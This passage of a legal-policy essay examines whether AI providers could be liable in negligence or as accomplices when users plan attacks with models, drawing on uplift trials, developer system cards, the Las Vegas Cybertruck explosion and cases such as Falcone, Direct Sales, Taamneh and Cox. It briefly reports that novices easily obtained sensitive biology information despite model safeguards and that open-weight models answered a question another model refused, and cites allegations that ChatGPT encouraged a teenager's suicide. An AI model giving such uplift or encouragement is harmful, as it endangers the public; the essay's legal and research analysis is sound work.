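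Ramakrishnan would not give developers blanket immunity for providing dual-use information. He describes a user who truthfully tells a model that he is a lawyer researching AI liability, receives information about suicide for his work, and then uses it to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable. He sees the case differently if the developer left out readily available monitoring that would have caught strong signs of a user's distress. Courts should perhaps set a high bar before sending such a claim to a jury, he writes, but they should not rule it out just because the information also has good uses. The same reasoning would apply to claims by a killer's victims. A provider would seldom be liable for accurately answering an ordinary question, but it could be liable if it ignored a long series of alarming messages.

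### How judges can limit these claims

A judge who thinks a whole category of claims would do more harm than good can rule that the defendant owed no duty. Ramakrishnan relies on comment h to section 19 of the Third Restatement, which discusses shops that sell cars and firearms. It is somewhat foreseeable that some buyers will drive irresponsibly or misuse their guns, but the comment calls it "troublesome" simply to start letting juries decide claims that a shop should have screened its customers. It recommends that judges first consider the public-policy implications. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licenses.

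If a state's highest court held that AI providers have no duty to screen ordinary subscribers, judges there would dismiss later failure-to-screen suits against any provider, however careless. A judge can also rule for a provider more narrowly, by accepting that it had a duty but concluding that no reasonable jury could find a breach or a causal link on the facts of the case. Ramakrishnan thinks it possible that judges should often dismiss misuse claims early in these ways.

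A court deciding whether to deny a duty of care can consider people outside the lawsuit. One accepted reason for denying a duty is that liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. A judge could therefore weigh the loss of useful information, as courts did in the publisher cases.

But courts would also return to the analogies when deciding whether a duty exists. A judge deciding whether an AI provider has a duty to screen its customers will naturally ask whether the provider is like a car dealer or a gun shop, and the provider's lawyers will cite *Gaines-Tabb* and *Arcadian*, both of which included no-duty rulings. A court can do without the comparisons only once it has accepted that a duty exists and the jury is judging the company's care. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states could split on the question, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

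### Whether negligence would turn into strict liability

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball illustrates strict liability with a neighbor's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. But in a negligence case, the quality of the fence is supposed to matter. The worry is that jurors who see the damaged car will conclude that the fence must have been bad, which would turn negligence into strict liability in practice.

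Ball's history of American tort law gives some support to this worry. He writes that in the mid-twentieth century, scholars and judges began to apply strict liability to products and made negligence easier to prove. By the 1980s, the resulting uncertainty had left vaccine makers, day care providers and even municipalities unable to afford insurance, or sometimes unable to get it at all. He reports the complaint that the system became a "lottery", in which companies paid sympathetic victims almost at random, however little the companies were to blame. States have since passed substantial reforms. Much of this history concerns strict products liability, so it is weaker evidence about a system that relies on negligence alone.

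Ramakrishnan's own proposals may be better evidence for the objection. He admits that the malfunction rule would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice. He also expects judges to demand less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as they have in other fields. In one case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. A federal appeals court made the defendant pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor.

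One shocking transcript could therefore supply much of the plaintiff's proof of both breach and causation against an AI provider. This is most likely when the model encouraged violence. Even then, the provider could show the jury its tests and safeguards, which would be no defense under strict liability. If a killer got an ordinary answer by hiding his purpose, the malfunction rule would probably not apply, and the objection is weaker.

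Uneven verdicts are harder to avoid. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The instruction doesn't specify how much testing a new model needs or how many suspicious conversations a company's staff should read, so two juries could hear the same evidence and disagree. Van der Merwe and colleagues note the argument that judges and juries lack the technical knowledge to decide such questions well. Expert witnesses can help, but Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the best-known independent testing groups, which also depend on those companies for model access.

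Appeals courts could reduce the unevenness by explaining what reasonable care requires, but only if cases reach them. Ball observes that most tort suits end in dismissal or settlement and very few go to trial. This is a weakness in a framework that depends on courts to refine the law case by case. In *Garcia*, for example, the parties settled before any appeals court had ruled.

### The effect on research into risks

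Ramakrishnan's own objection applies to tort liability in general. A company that studies the dangers of its product creates records that may later help a plaintiff show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A purely self-interested company may therefore prefer not to study those dangers.

The same records can help the defense. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and the model had passed. A company confident in its tests has a reason to keep good records. The incentive to avoid looking for problems is strongest when a company suspects it would find a bad one that would be expensive to fix.

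Makers of cars and other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan thinks frontier AI lacks adequate oversight of this kind, despite the new safety laws in California and New York. The public also relies unusually heavily on AI companies to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise and the newest models.

Liability can affect how a company releases a model. Hosted access can leave a record of what each customer did. If an attacker uses an open-weight model, victims will often struggle to prove which one he used, so a developer might choose to release open weights, the riskier option, partly because they are harder to trace. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law counters this incentive, because a jury may find it careless to choose the riskier release without a good reason.

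Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested in 2024 that legislatures might address the problem by requiring companies to investigate risks, by treating such investigations as evidence of care, or by replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would solve the problem only partly at best, because proof that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and make juries more generous to plaintiffs.

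### What regulation would add

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. Independent experts in government or private firms would need legal power to check that developers do this well. Legislatures could also use damages to encourage investigation. A developer that harmed someone might pay extra if it had not tried to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had never hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors might be personally liable for the failure to hire evaluators. He doubts that these liability measures would be enough, since any prospect of liability gives a company some reason not to investigate.

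This goes well beyond *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, the RAND primer he wrote in 2024 with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. The primer explains existing tort law to developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training, to help them understand a developer's exposure to liability and how to reduce it. In the 2026 article, he argues about which rules courts should adopt. Ramakrishnan has also changed his mind about regulation. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging.

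Ramakrishnan is fairly close to Ball on oversight. In 2025 they wrote together that a chief task of frontier AI regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. But Ball would protect certified developers from claims over customers' misuse, while Ramakrishnan would keep tort law as a backstop because regulators may lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that even conditional protection from lawsuits gives companies less reason to do more than the rules require, which could keep safety practices from improving while the field is still learning. A provider's certificate would normally end a suit by a killer's victims under Ball's plan, but under ordinary negligence law a jury would weigh it with other evidence of the company's care.

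## Whether information contributes to an attack as a chemical does

A jury that finds a provider careless still has to decide whether the carelessness caused the deaths. With fertilizer, part of the answer is obvious, because a bomb cannot go off without explosive material. Information from an AI model may have added nothing, since the killer may have already known it or could have found it in a textbook. On this view, information contributes less to an attack than a chemical does, and victims of an AI-assisted killing have a harder case to prove than the victims of the fertilizer bombs had.

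The opposing view is that a contribution should be judged by what the attacker lacked. When materials are as easy to get as fertilizer from a farm cooperative, most people who try to build a bomb and fail will fail for lack of skill, so a source that gives them the skill helps them more than the seller of the materials does.

Each view fits some attacks. Firing a legally bought rifle into a crowd takes little instruction, while someone who wants to spread a disease needs a great deal and may also struggle to get the materials. An attacker who needs a material also doesn't necessarily need a particular seller. The Oklahoma City bombers needed ammonium nitrate, but they did not need ICI's if another company's product was on sale nearby.

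### Three questions about cause

Suppose the man in the invented case was stuck on one step of his plan, and the model explained it when a reasonable safeguard would have made it refuse. To settle factual cause, the jury has to decide whether he would have solved the problem anyway, given up, or tried something less deadly if the model had refused. A jury judging the merchant would have to decide the same thing about a refused sale.

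Substitutability, meaning whether the killer could have obtained the same help elsewhere, is formally part of factual cause. It needs separate attention because it can defeat a claim even when everyone agrees that the killer used the defendant's product. The merchant can point to other shops that would have sold the chemical, and the provider to other models and websites. The provider's alternatives are usually easier to reach. A second purchase takes money and a trip, and gives another seller a chance to refuse, while a second search may take a minute. But the provider's alternatives may not be equivalent, because a beginner may be able to use one explanation and not another, whereas one bag of a chemical is about as good as the next.

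If every supplier could argue that a competitor could have supplied the same thing, all of them might escape liability. The law partly prevents this. When two carelessly set fires merge and burn down a house, courts generally hold both fire-setters liable, although either fire would have been enough. That exception covers only causes that actually contributed to the harm. It could help the victims if the man had asked two models and each had given him everything he needed, but ordinarily not if he had asked only one and the other was merely available.

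Proximate cause is a separate question from factual cause. A provider whose model was indispensable to a killing could still win if a judge thought the crime unforeseeable. A provider that had predicted exactly this kind of attack would also win if the attacker would have carried it out without the model. The difference between a material and information matters mostly for factual cause, but the negligence claims in *Gaines-Tabb* failed for lack of proximate cause.

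### What controlled trials have found

Researchers can measure uplift by setting two similar groups the same tasks and giving only one of them AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that modeled parts of producing a virus. They got goals but no instructions. The judges did not know who had used AI.

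On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the three central tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at one task, growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent without AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made them less likely to succeed, to 2.62.

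The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Forecasters had expected 12 percent to succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. At the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested skill alone, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies. An attacker who had to find his own would face further obstacles.

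AI made much more difference to work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts' scores were available for four of the sets, and on three of those, novices with AI beat experts who worked without it. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But people who can answer such questions correctly may still be unable to produce anything in a laboratory.

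Both trials used models from about mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models might help novices more in the laboratory if bad advice, and not only poor manual skill, had held back the participants. To check whether bad advice had played a part, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks from the Hong trial for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set before any hands-on work.

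By the original count, 56 people requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials with the right method, so the success rate among those who could have succeeded was as high as 41 percent, rather than 21 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. This is good evidence that AI advice has improved, but they did not test the newer models with new novices.

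SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Hong trial supports them in part, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. In court, though, the argument could help a provider. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and if a beginner can learn the skills from videos, he has less need of a model.

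### What developers report about newer models

Few developers used to publish human trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies in July of that year, listed a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft, but not carry out, a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some used a version of Claude without safeguards, and others had only basic internet resources. Zhang and colleagues note that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

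Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, assesses a much newer model. The company treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. A model crosses the company's lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the upper threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons.

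These classifications are cautious judgments and do not measure uplift. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. When it is unsure, it treats the model as having passed and applies the matching safeguards. It found Mythos 5.1 only modestly different from Opus 5.5 in this area. The words "significantly help" do not show that the model helped a particular attacker, though a victims' lawyer would quote them.

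The tests behind the classification gave mixed results. Experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The median score among biologists was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Seven of the nine said they could not have completed the task without it, but no team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot confirm their impression.

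Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a dangerous agent. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while the others carried them forward. This complicates causation, because the victims' case is strongest when the killer could have done nothing alone, but such a killer is also the most likely to be misled by the model's errors.

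MCNAIR's outside review found that the company's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons depended heavily on such human-run tests. Results also vary between models on sale at the same time. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its smaller Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop these weapons. A plaintiff would therefore need evidence about the model the killer used, at the time he used it. The mid-2025 trials may understate what a later model can do, and an assessment of Opus 5.5 is weak evidence about an attack planned with a less capable model. None of this work measures how much AI helps someone plan a shooting.

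### From an average to one attacker

Suppose that 2 of every 100 people who attempt a certain attack without AI succeed, and that 3 of every 100 succeed with a model's help (these figures are invented). The model accounts for one of those three successes, so if all we know about a killer is that he used the model and succeeded, the chance that he needed its help is one in three. Victims in a civil case normally have to prove that causation is "more likely than not", meaning a chance above one half, so they would lose on these figures alone. If the model's help raised the success rate to 5 in 100, it would account for three of the five successes, or 60 percent, which would be enough to prove causation.

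In general, the share of successes attributable to help is the success rate with help minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with help. The share exceeds one half when help more than doubles the chance of success, however small the original chance. The same arithmetic applies in suits over drugs and industrial chemicals, where some courts look for studies in which exposure more than doubled the risk.

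The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues, 1.42, gives a share of about 30 percent. The top of their range gives about 62 percent, and the bottom means that AI reduced success, so the estimate could not decide a lawsuit for either side. The figure from Zhang and colleagues would give 76 percent, but as a share of correct answers rather than of completed attacks.

These trials also don't match the legal question, because both compared people who had several companies' models with people who had none. The victims in the invented case must show what one provider's carelessness changed when other companies' models were still available. If the carelessness was a missing filter, the right experiment would compare the same model with and without that filter. The Hong trial used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so it could not show what such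 filters prevent.

The formula can also understate the model's contribution. It assumes that the model's help never ruins an attack that would otherwise have worked, but the transcripts from the Hong trial contain a lot of bad advice. In the invented example, suppose the model misled one of the two people who would have succeeded without it. Two others must then have succeeded because of it to bring the total to three. The model would account for two thirds of the successes, although the rates are the same as before. The provider would therefore face a stronger claim because its model was unreliable.

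Causation is also harder to judge when a model only speeds up an attack. In the Hong trial, the AI group learned to grow cells about six days sooner than the internet group. Without a model, a killer might have attacked a month later, when different people were present. The families of those who died could argue that the model's help caused their deaths, even though an attack would have happened anyway. A judge might be reluctant to let a whole case depend on dates, but a study that counts only final successes would not measure the time saved.

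Above all, an average for a group doesn't establish how much help a particular attacker needed. A trained chemist may need none, while a novice who had failed for months may have needed all of it. For this reason, judges are wary of relying on percentages alone. If one company owns 60 percent of a town's buses and an unidentified bus hits a cyclist, many courts would want further evidence that the bus was that company's. Similarly, a trial of a model can show that it is able to make a difference, which can affect how believable it is that the model helped a particular attacker. To prove that it did, his victims would need evidence such as failed attempts before a conversation, notes copied from an answer, or a change of plan the next day. The link between the model's help and the attack would be easier to see if the help fitted his particular problem.

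### Help that was available elsewhere

The most familiar defense is that the information was already public. The trials test this quite directly, because the participants without AI could search the same public internet. In the Hong trial, they finished the central tasks about as often as the AI group, which supports the defense. In the computer-based study, they did far worse than the AI group, although participants found a few of the questions posted online in full. So information can be public without being much use to a beginner, who has to find it, recognize it as correct and adapt it to the task.

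A provider's defense is stronger if other AI models would have given the same help. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) shows how easy it can be to get help from another model. Several models received a harmless question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but the older Claude Opus 5 and all the open-weight models answered. A specialist graded the two best answers, both from open-weight models, at 85 percent, and one of them cost five cents.

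If a provider's only fault was that its model answered a question like this, a refusal would probably have changed very little. But this was one harmless question with one grader. The victims could reply that the answer in their case was harder to get, or that the killer did not know how to run an open-weight model. Whether he would have used the alternative matters as much as whether it existed. A man who had used one chatbot for months and gave up on other projects whenever he met an obstacle might have stopped at a refusal.

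The defense grows stronger as more companies carelessly release models that give dangerous help, because each can argue that the killer would have gone to another. Chemical sellers can make the same argument, but it is harder to sustain where they must check or record their customers, because the next shop might have refused him. Under the ordinary test of factual cause, it does not matter that a rival's carelessness created the alternative. A court troubled by this result might use the looser "substantial factor" test.

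### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck packed with fireworks exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The man inside, Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the blast. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes police slides of questions he had asked several days earlier about explosives and where he could legally buy guns, fireworks and explosive material along his route.

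Sheriff Kevin McMahill told reporters that this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device" (MPR News, 2025). OpenAI replied in a statement that ChatGPT had responded with information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned against harmful or illegal activities (The Jerusalem Post).

If one of the injured people had sued OpenAI, the sheriff's statement would have helped to show that Livelsberger used the answers, but not that he needed them. The plaintiff would have had to identify a particular answer that OpenAI should have prevented and show that without it the explosion would not have happened or would not have hurt anyone. The physical evidence might not have supported that. Investigators were still examining what had set off the explosion at the time of the police announcement, according to a news report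 copied by techyes. If the answers did not cover the way the explosion began, they may have contributed nothing.

Livelsberger's background would also count against the plaintiff. A study of inexperienced undergraduates is weak evidence about a Green Beret, who may have learned more about explosives from the Army than from a chatbot. OpenAI could add that he might have found a fireworks shop with any map or search engine. The plaintiff's best reply would be that he had only a few days, and that a chatbot can gather scattered facts faster than a search. To support that reply, she would need his search history and the full conversations, which could show whether he had looked elsewhere first and failed.

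The warnings would not help OpenAI much on causation, since a man planning to kill himself in an explosion is unlikely to heed them. They might even help the plaintiff on foreseeability, as evidence that OpenAI had anticipated questions like his from people with bad intentions.

By contrast, a shop that sold him the fireworks could hardly deny that its goods were in the truck if investigators traced them, although it could still say that he would have bought fireworks elsewhere. Like OpenAI, it would also argue that his crime was a superseding cause. That argument was fairly strong for OpenAI in January 2025, when McMahill could say that he knew of no earlier use of ChatGPT for such a purpose.

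## General supply and help tailored to one customer

Help tailored to one attacker's problem makes causation easier to prove. It can also make the supplier look more blameworthy, which matters most in a claim for aiding and abetting.

Suppose a hardware shop sells a burglar a crowbar, and a locksmith studies the burglar's photograph of a particular back door and explains how to open it. The shop learns almost nothing about the buyer's intentions from the sale, since most people who buy crowbars are honest, and it could avoid helping burglars only by questioning or refusing everybody. The locksmith gives more useful help, and he had to think about the door to give it, so he probably guessed what the burglar was planning. People who tailor their help to a plan usually know something about it, but an AI model can tailor its help to a plan that nobody at the provider has heard of.

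### Sugar sellers and a morphine wholesaler

In 1937 and 1938, about twenty-two illegal stills were running within fifty miles of Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged sixty-eight people with conspiracy, including several who only supplied sugar, yeast and cans. Joseph Falcone bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months and sold them to three wholesale grocers, who passed some of it on to distillers. One of those grocers, Alberico, also sold cans directly to distillers, and a witness heard him refuse credit to one of them because "your business is too risky."

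In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit assumed that the sellers knew where their goods were going and asked whether that knowledge alone makes a seller of innocent goods a conspirator or an abettor. Several other appeals courts had said it did, but the Second Circuit reversed the sellers' convictions. LexPlug's *United States v. Falcone* states the rule as requiring, beyond knowledge, that the seller actively promote the venture or have a stake in its outcome.

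The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) upheld the result on a narrower ground. The evidence showed at most that the sellers knew of the illegal distilling, not that they knew the distillers had conspired with one another. The justices did not decide whether a seller who knew of the conspiracy would be guilty, and they noted that nobody had charged these sellers with aiding and abetting the distilling itself. An AI provider that cites *Falcone* for a general freedom to sell to known criminals is therefore relying more on Hand's opinion than on the Supreme Court's.

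Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. Its customer, Dr. John Tate, practiced in a South Carolina community of about 2,000 people. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets in a little over two years, more than a hundred times the normal rate, and resold them to addicts and dealers.

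The company had encouraged this trade by offering 50 percent discounts on narcotics and listing them in lots of up to 5,000 tablets. In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted physicians were buying narcotics from it. The company then stopped sending Tate more than 1,000 tablets per order. But when he ordered 1,100, it sent 1,000, told him to reorder the rest separately, and enclosed a sticker suggesting that he anticipate future needs and use the discounts.

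The justices distinguished sugar and cans, which anyone could buy freely, from morphine, which the law restricted. A sudden rise in a customer's sugar orders might at most justify suspicion, but the same rise in morphine orders could prove that the seller knew of a crime, because morphine diverted from lawful channels normally went to addicts. Besides knowledge, conspiracy requires intent to further the crime. The jury could infer that intent from the long course of sales, the company's efforts to increase them, and profits it knew could come only from Tate's illegal business. It did not matter that nobody from the company had ever met him. In a footnote, the Court allowed sellers fairly broad latitude even when they know of the buyer's wrongful use, provided they do not stimulate or incite the purchases.

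The tablets Tate bought were the same ones other customers bought, so *Direct Sales* shows that a supplier of standard goods can become an accomplice through its dealings with one buyer. The provider of a hosted model rarely deals with a subscriber that way. If the subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, the provider earns nothing extra when he uses the model to plan a killing, and it has no stake in the killing.

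The distinction between sugar and morphine is more useful to victims. Most of what a model explains is like sugar, because many people have honest reasons to ask about it. Help with a dangerous pathogen is closer to morphine, because few private customers need it, and a long series of such requests reveals more about a customer than a long series of cooking questions. But Congress had restricted morphine, whereas the limits on a model's answers are often the provider's own policy. A court might hesitate to find that a customer who tests those voluntary limits has put the provider on notice that he is a criminal.

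### The conviction of Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than a thousand tons of a dual-use industrial chemical during the 1980s. Iraq made it into mustard gas, which its forces used against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. An appeals court raised his sentence from 15 to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but shortened the sentence slightly.

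Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry. The appeals court found that he had known it would be used to make poison gas, and that he was aware the Iraqi government would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. Dutch judges convicted him only of the crime that matched his knowledge, and acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not prove that he knew of any intention to destroy the Kurds as a group.

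Van Anraat's case shows that the seller of a dual-use product can be criminally liable for what the buyer does with it. He did not have to adapt the chemical to Iraq's needs to be liable, because he knew what Iraq would do with it. But he supplied one government for years, in very large quantities. An AI provider would be in a similar position if its managers had negotiated a contract with a weapons program, but not if one of its many subscribers turned out to be a murderer. Dutch criminal law also accepts a looser form of intent than American courts usually require of an accomplice. In Dutch law, it can be enough to knowingly accept a considerable chance of the result.

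### Social media, guns and internet connections

Since 2023, the Supreme Court has ruled three times on when a supplier is liable for a customer's wrongdoing. None of these rulings is binding in a state-law suit over a killing, but in the first two the Court drew on the judge-made law of aiding and abetting.

*Taamneh* arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family said that Facebook, Google and Twitter had knowingly let the group recruit and raise funds on their services. The U.S. Supreme Court began with *Halberstam v. Welch*, an appeals court decision that held Linda Hamilton liable for a murder a burglar committed during one of his burglaries. She was not there, but she had turned his loot into usable money. Liability under *Halberstam* requires that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part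 in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for all nine justices, weighed knowledge and assistance together. The less substantial the help, the stronger the evidence of a guilty mind must be, while direct and extraordinary help makes it easier to infer that the defendant consciously took part. The platforms' help was remote. They had built services for the general public and then failed to stop the group from using them. The family did not allege that the group had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had given it special treatment or encouragement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a short concurrence that she joined on the understanding that the ruling was narrow, according to the law firm Akerman.

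Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to hold seven American gun manufacturers responsible for weapons that reached drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that merchants do not become liable merely by knowing that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur" (Weil, Gotshal & Manges, 2025). Howe (2025) reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that the complaint also did not identify the dealers who had supposedly broken the law. Kagan added that a manufacturer is not an accomplice to "every unaffiliated retailer" it fails to keep within the law (Reason, *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

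An AI provider can use the first point directly, because it too is aware of misuse only in general terms. The second point fits less well, because the gun makers sold through middlemen they did not control, while the provider of a hosted model deals directly with its subscriber. The victims in the invented case can also name the man and point to the conversations.

*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in March 2026, involved an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying individual subscribers' connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers but ended service to only 32 for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies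 $1 billion.

In *Cox*, Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe and doing too little about it is not enough. A service is "tailored" to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use. A chatbot's reply can be tailored in a different sense, by fitting one person's crime, but the service as a whole still has many lawful uses and would not count as tailored under *Cox*.

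Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had wrongly closed off other kinds of liability. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law can treat him as intending to help, even if he would rather nobody got hurt. Cox did not know who would infringe, because each notice identified only an internet connection, which several people in a house or thousands at a university might share. Sotomayor's reasoning is better than the majority's for victims of an AI-assisted killing. It is also no less relevant to their suits, since the majority announced a rule for copyright and did not discuss physical injury.

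### A general service that tailors every answer

Suppose the man in the invented case tells the model that his first attempt failed. The model asks what he did, finds two mistakes and suggests a correction. A human consultant who did this would be much more like the locksmith than the hardware shop. The provider will reply that it offers every subscriber the same general service, which consists of fitting answers to questions.

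*Taamneh* gives this reply some support. The platforms' algorithms also produced individual results, choosing posts and videos based on each user's history. But Thomas called them part of the infrastructure, "agnostic" about content, because they matched any material with anyone likely to view it. On that reasoning, special treatment means treating one customer differently from the others, so a model that corrects everyone's mistakes does not give a killer special treatment by correcting his.

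Victims can point out that the algorithms in *Taamneh* sorted material that other people had made, while a model writes the help itself. The family in *Taamneh* also could not connect the platforms to the planning of the attack, which is what the man used the model for. And the Court described platforms that did little to inspect content before users posted it. An AI company that trains its model to distinguish acceptable requests from dangerous ones is not agnostic about content in that way. But it does so to prevent crime, and the majority counted Cox's warnings to infringers in Cox's favor.

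The victims have the stronger argument about the amount of help. Correcting the errors in one person's plan is more direct assistance than hosting his videos, so a court following *Taamneh* should accept weaker proof of the provider's state of mind. But it must still require some proof. Direct help normally suggests a guilty mind because a human helper must understand what he is doing to give it. When software gives the help, a court can't infer from the help alone that anyone at the company had a guilty mind.

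Tailored help could also matter in a products liability claim, which does not require a guilty mind, because victims could invoke the "substantial participation" exception to the raw-material rule. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of products liability law, technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. A fertilizer company that told a customer how to store its pellets would therefore fall outside the exception, but a model that works through an attacker's whole plan goes well beyond advice about a component.

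### Whether a model's knowledge counts as its provider's

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it much of what its people learn in their jobs. If a customer tells a chemical merchant's clerk that he wants to kill a crowd, and the clerk sells to him anyway, the merchant will have trouble claiming it didn't know. If the customer types the same words to an AI model, the provider's employees may never see them.

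The case for attributing the model's knowledge to the provider starts from this contrast. The provider has given its model the clerk's job of dealing with customers. It would be strange if a company could avoid having knowledge by replacing its staff with software, especially software that understands customers well enough to do the work. The model also used what the man had told it, rather than just storing it, to find the faults in his plan. People would judge whether a human adviser had understood him in the same way.

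The opposing case is that current law does not recognize such knowledge. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent and is instead an instrument of whoever uses it. The usual rule that attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer therefore does not apply. Krook reaches a similar conclusion about British criminal law, where an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and an AI system counts as software or property.

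Fairness is also a concern. Aiding and abetting is a serious accusation, and Thomas defined it in *Taamneh* as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong. If nobody at the provider decided to help a killer, calling the company his accomplice seems to misdescribe what it did wrong. The idea might also reach too far. An email company's spam filter processes every message, and an online chemical shop may have a box for delivery instructions that no one reads. Few people would say that either company knows about a murder plot that a customer typed into an email or that box.

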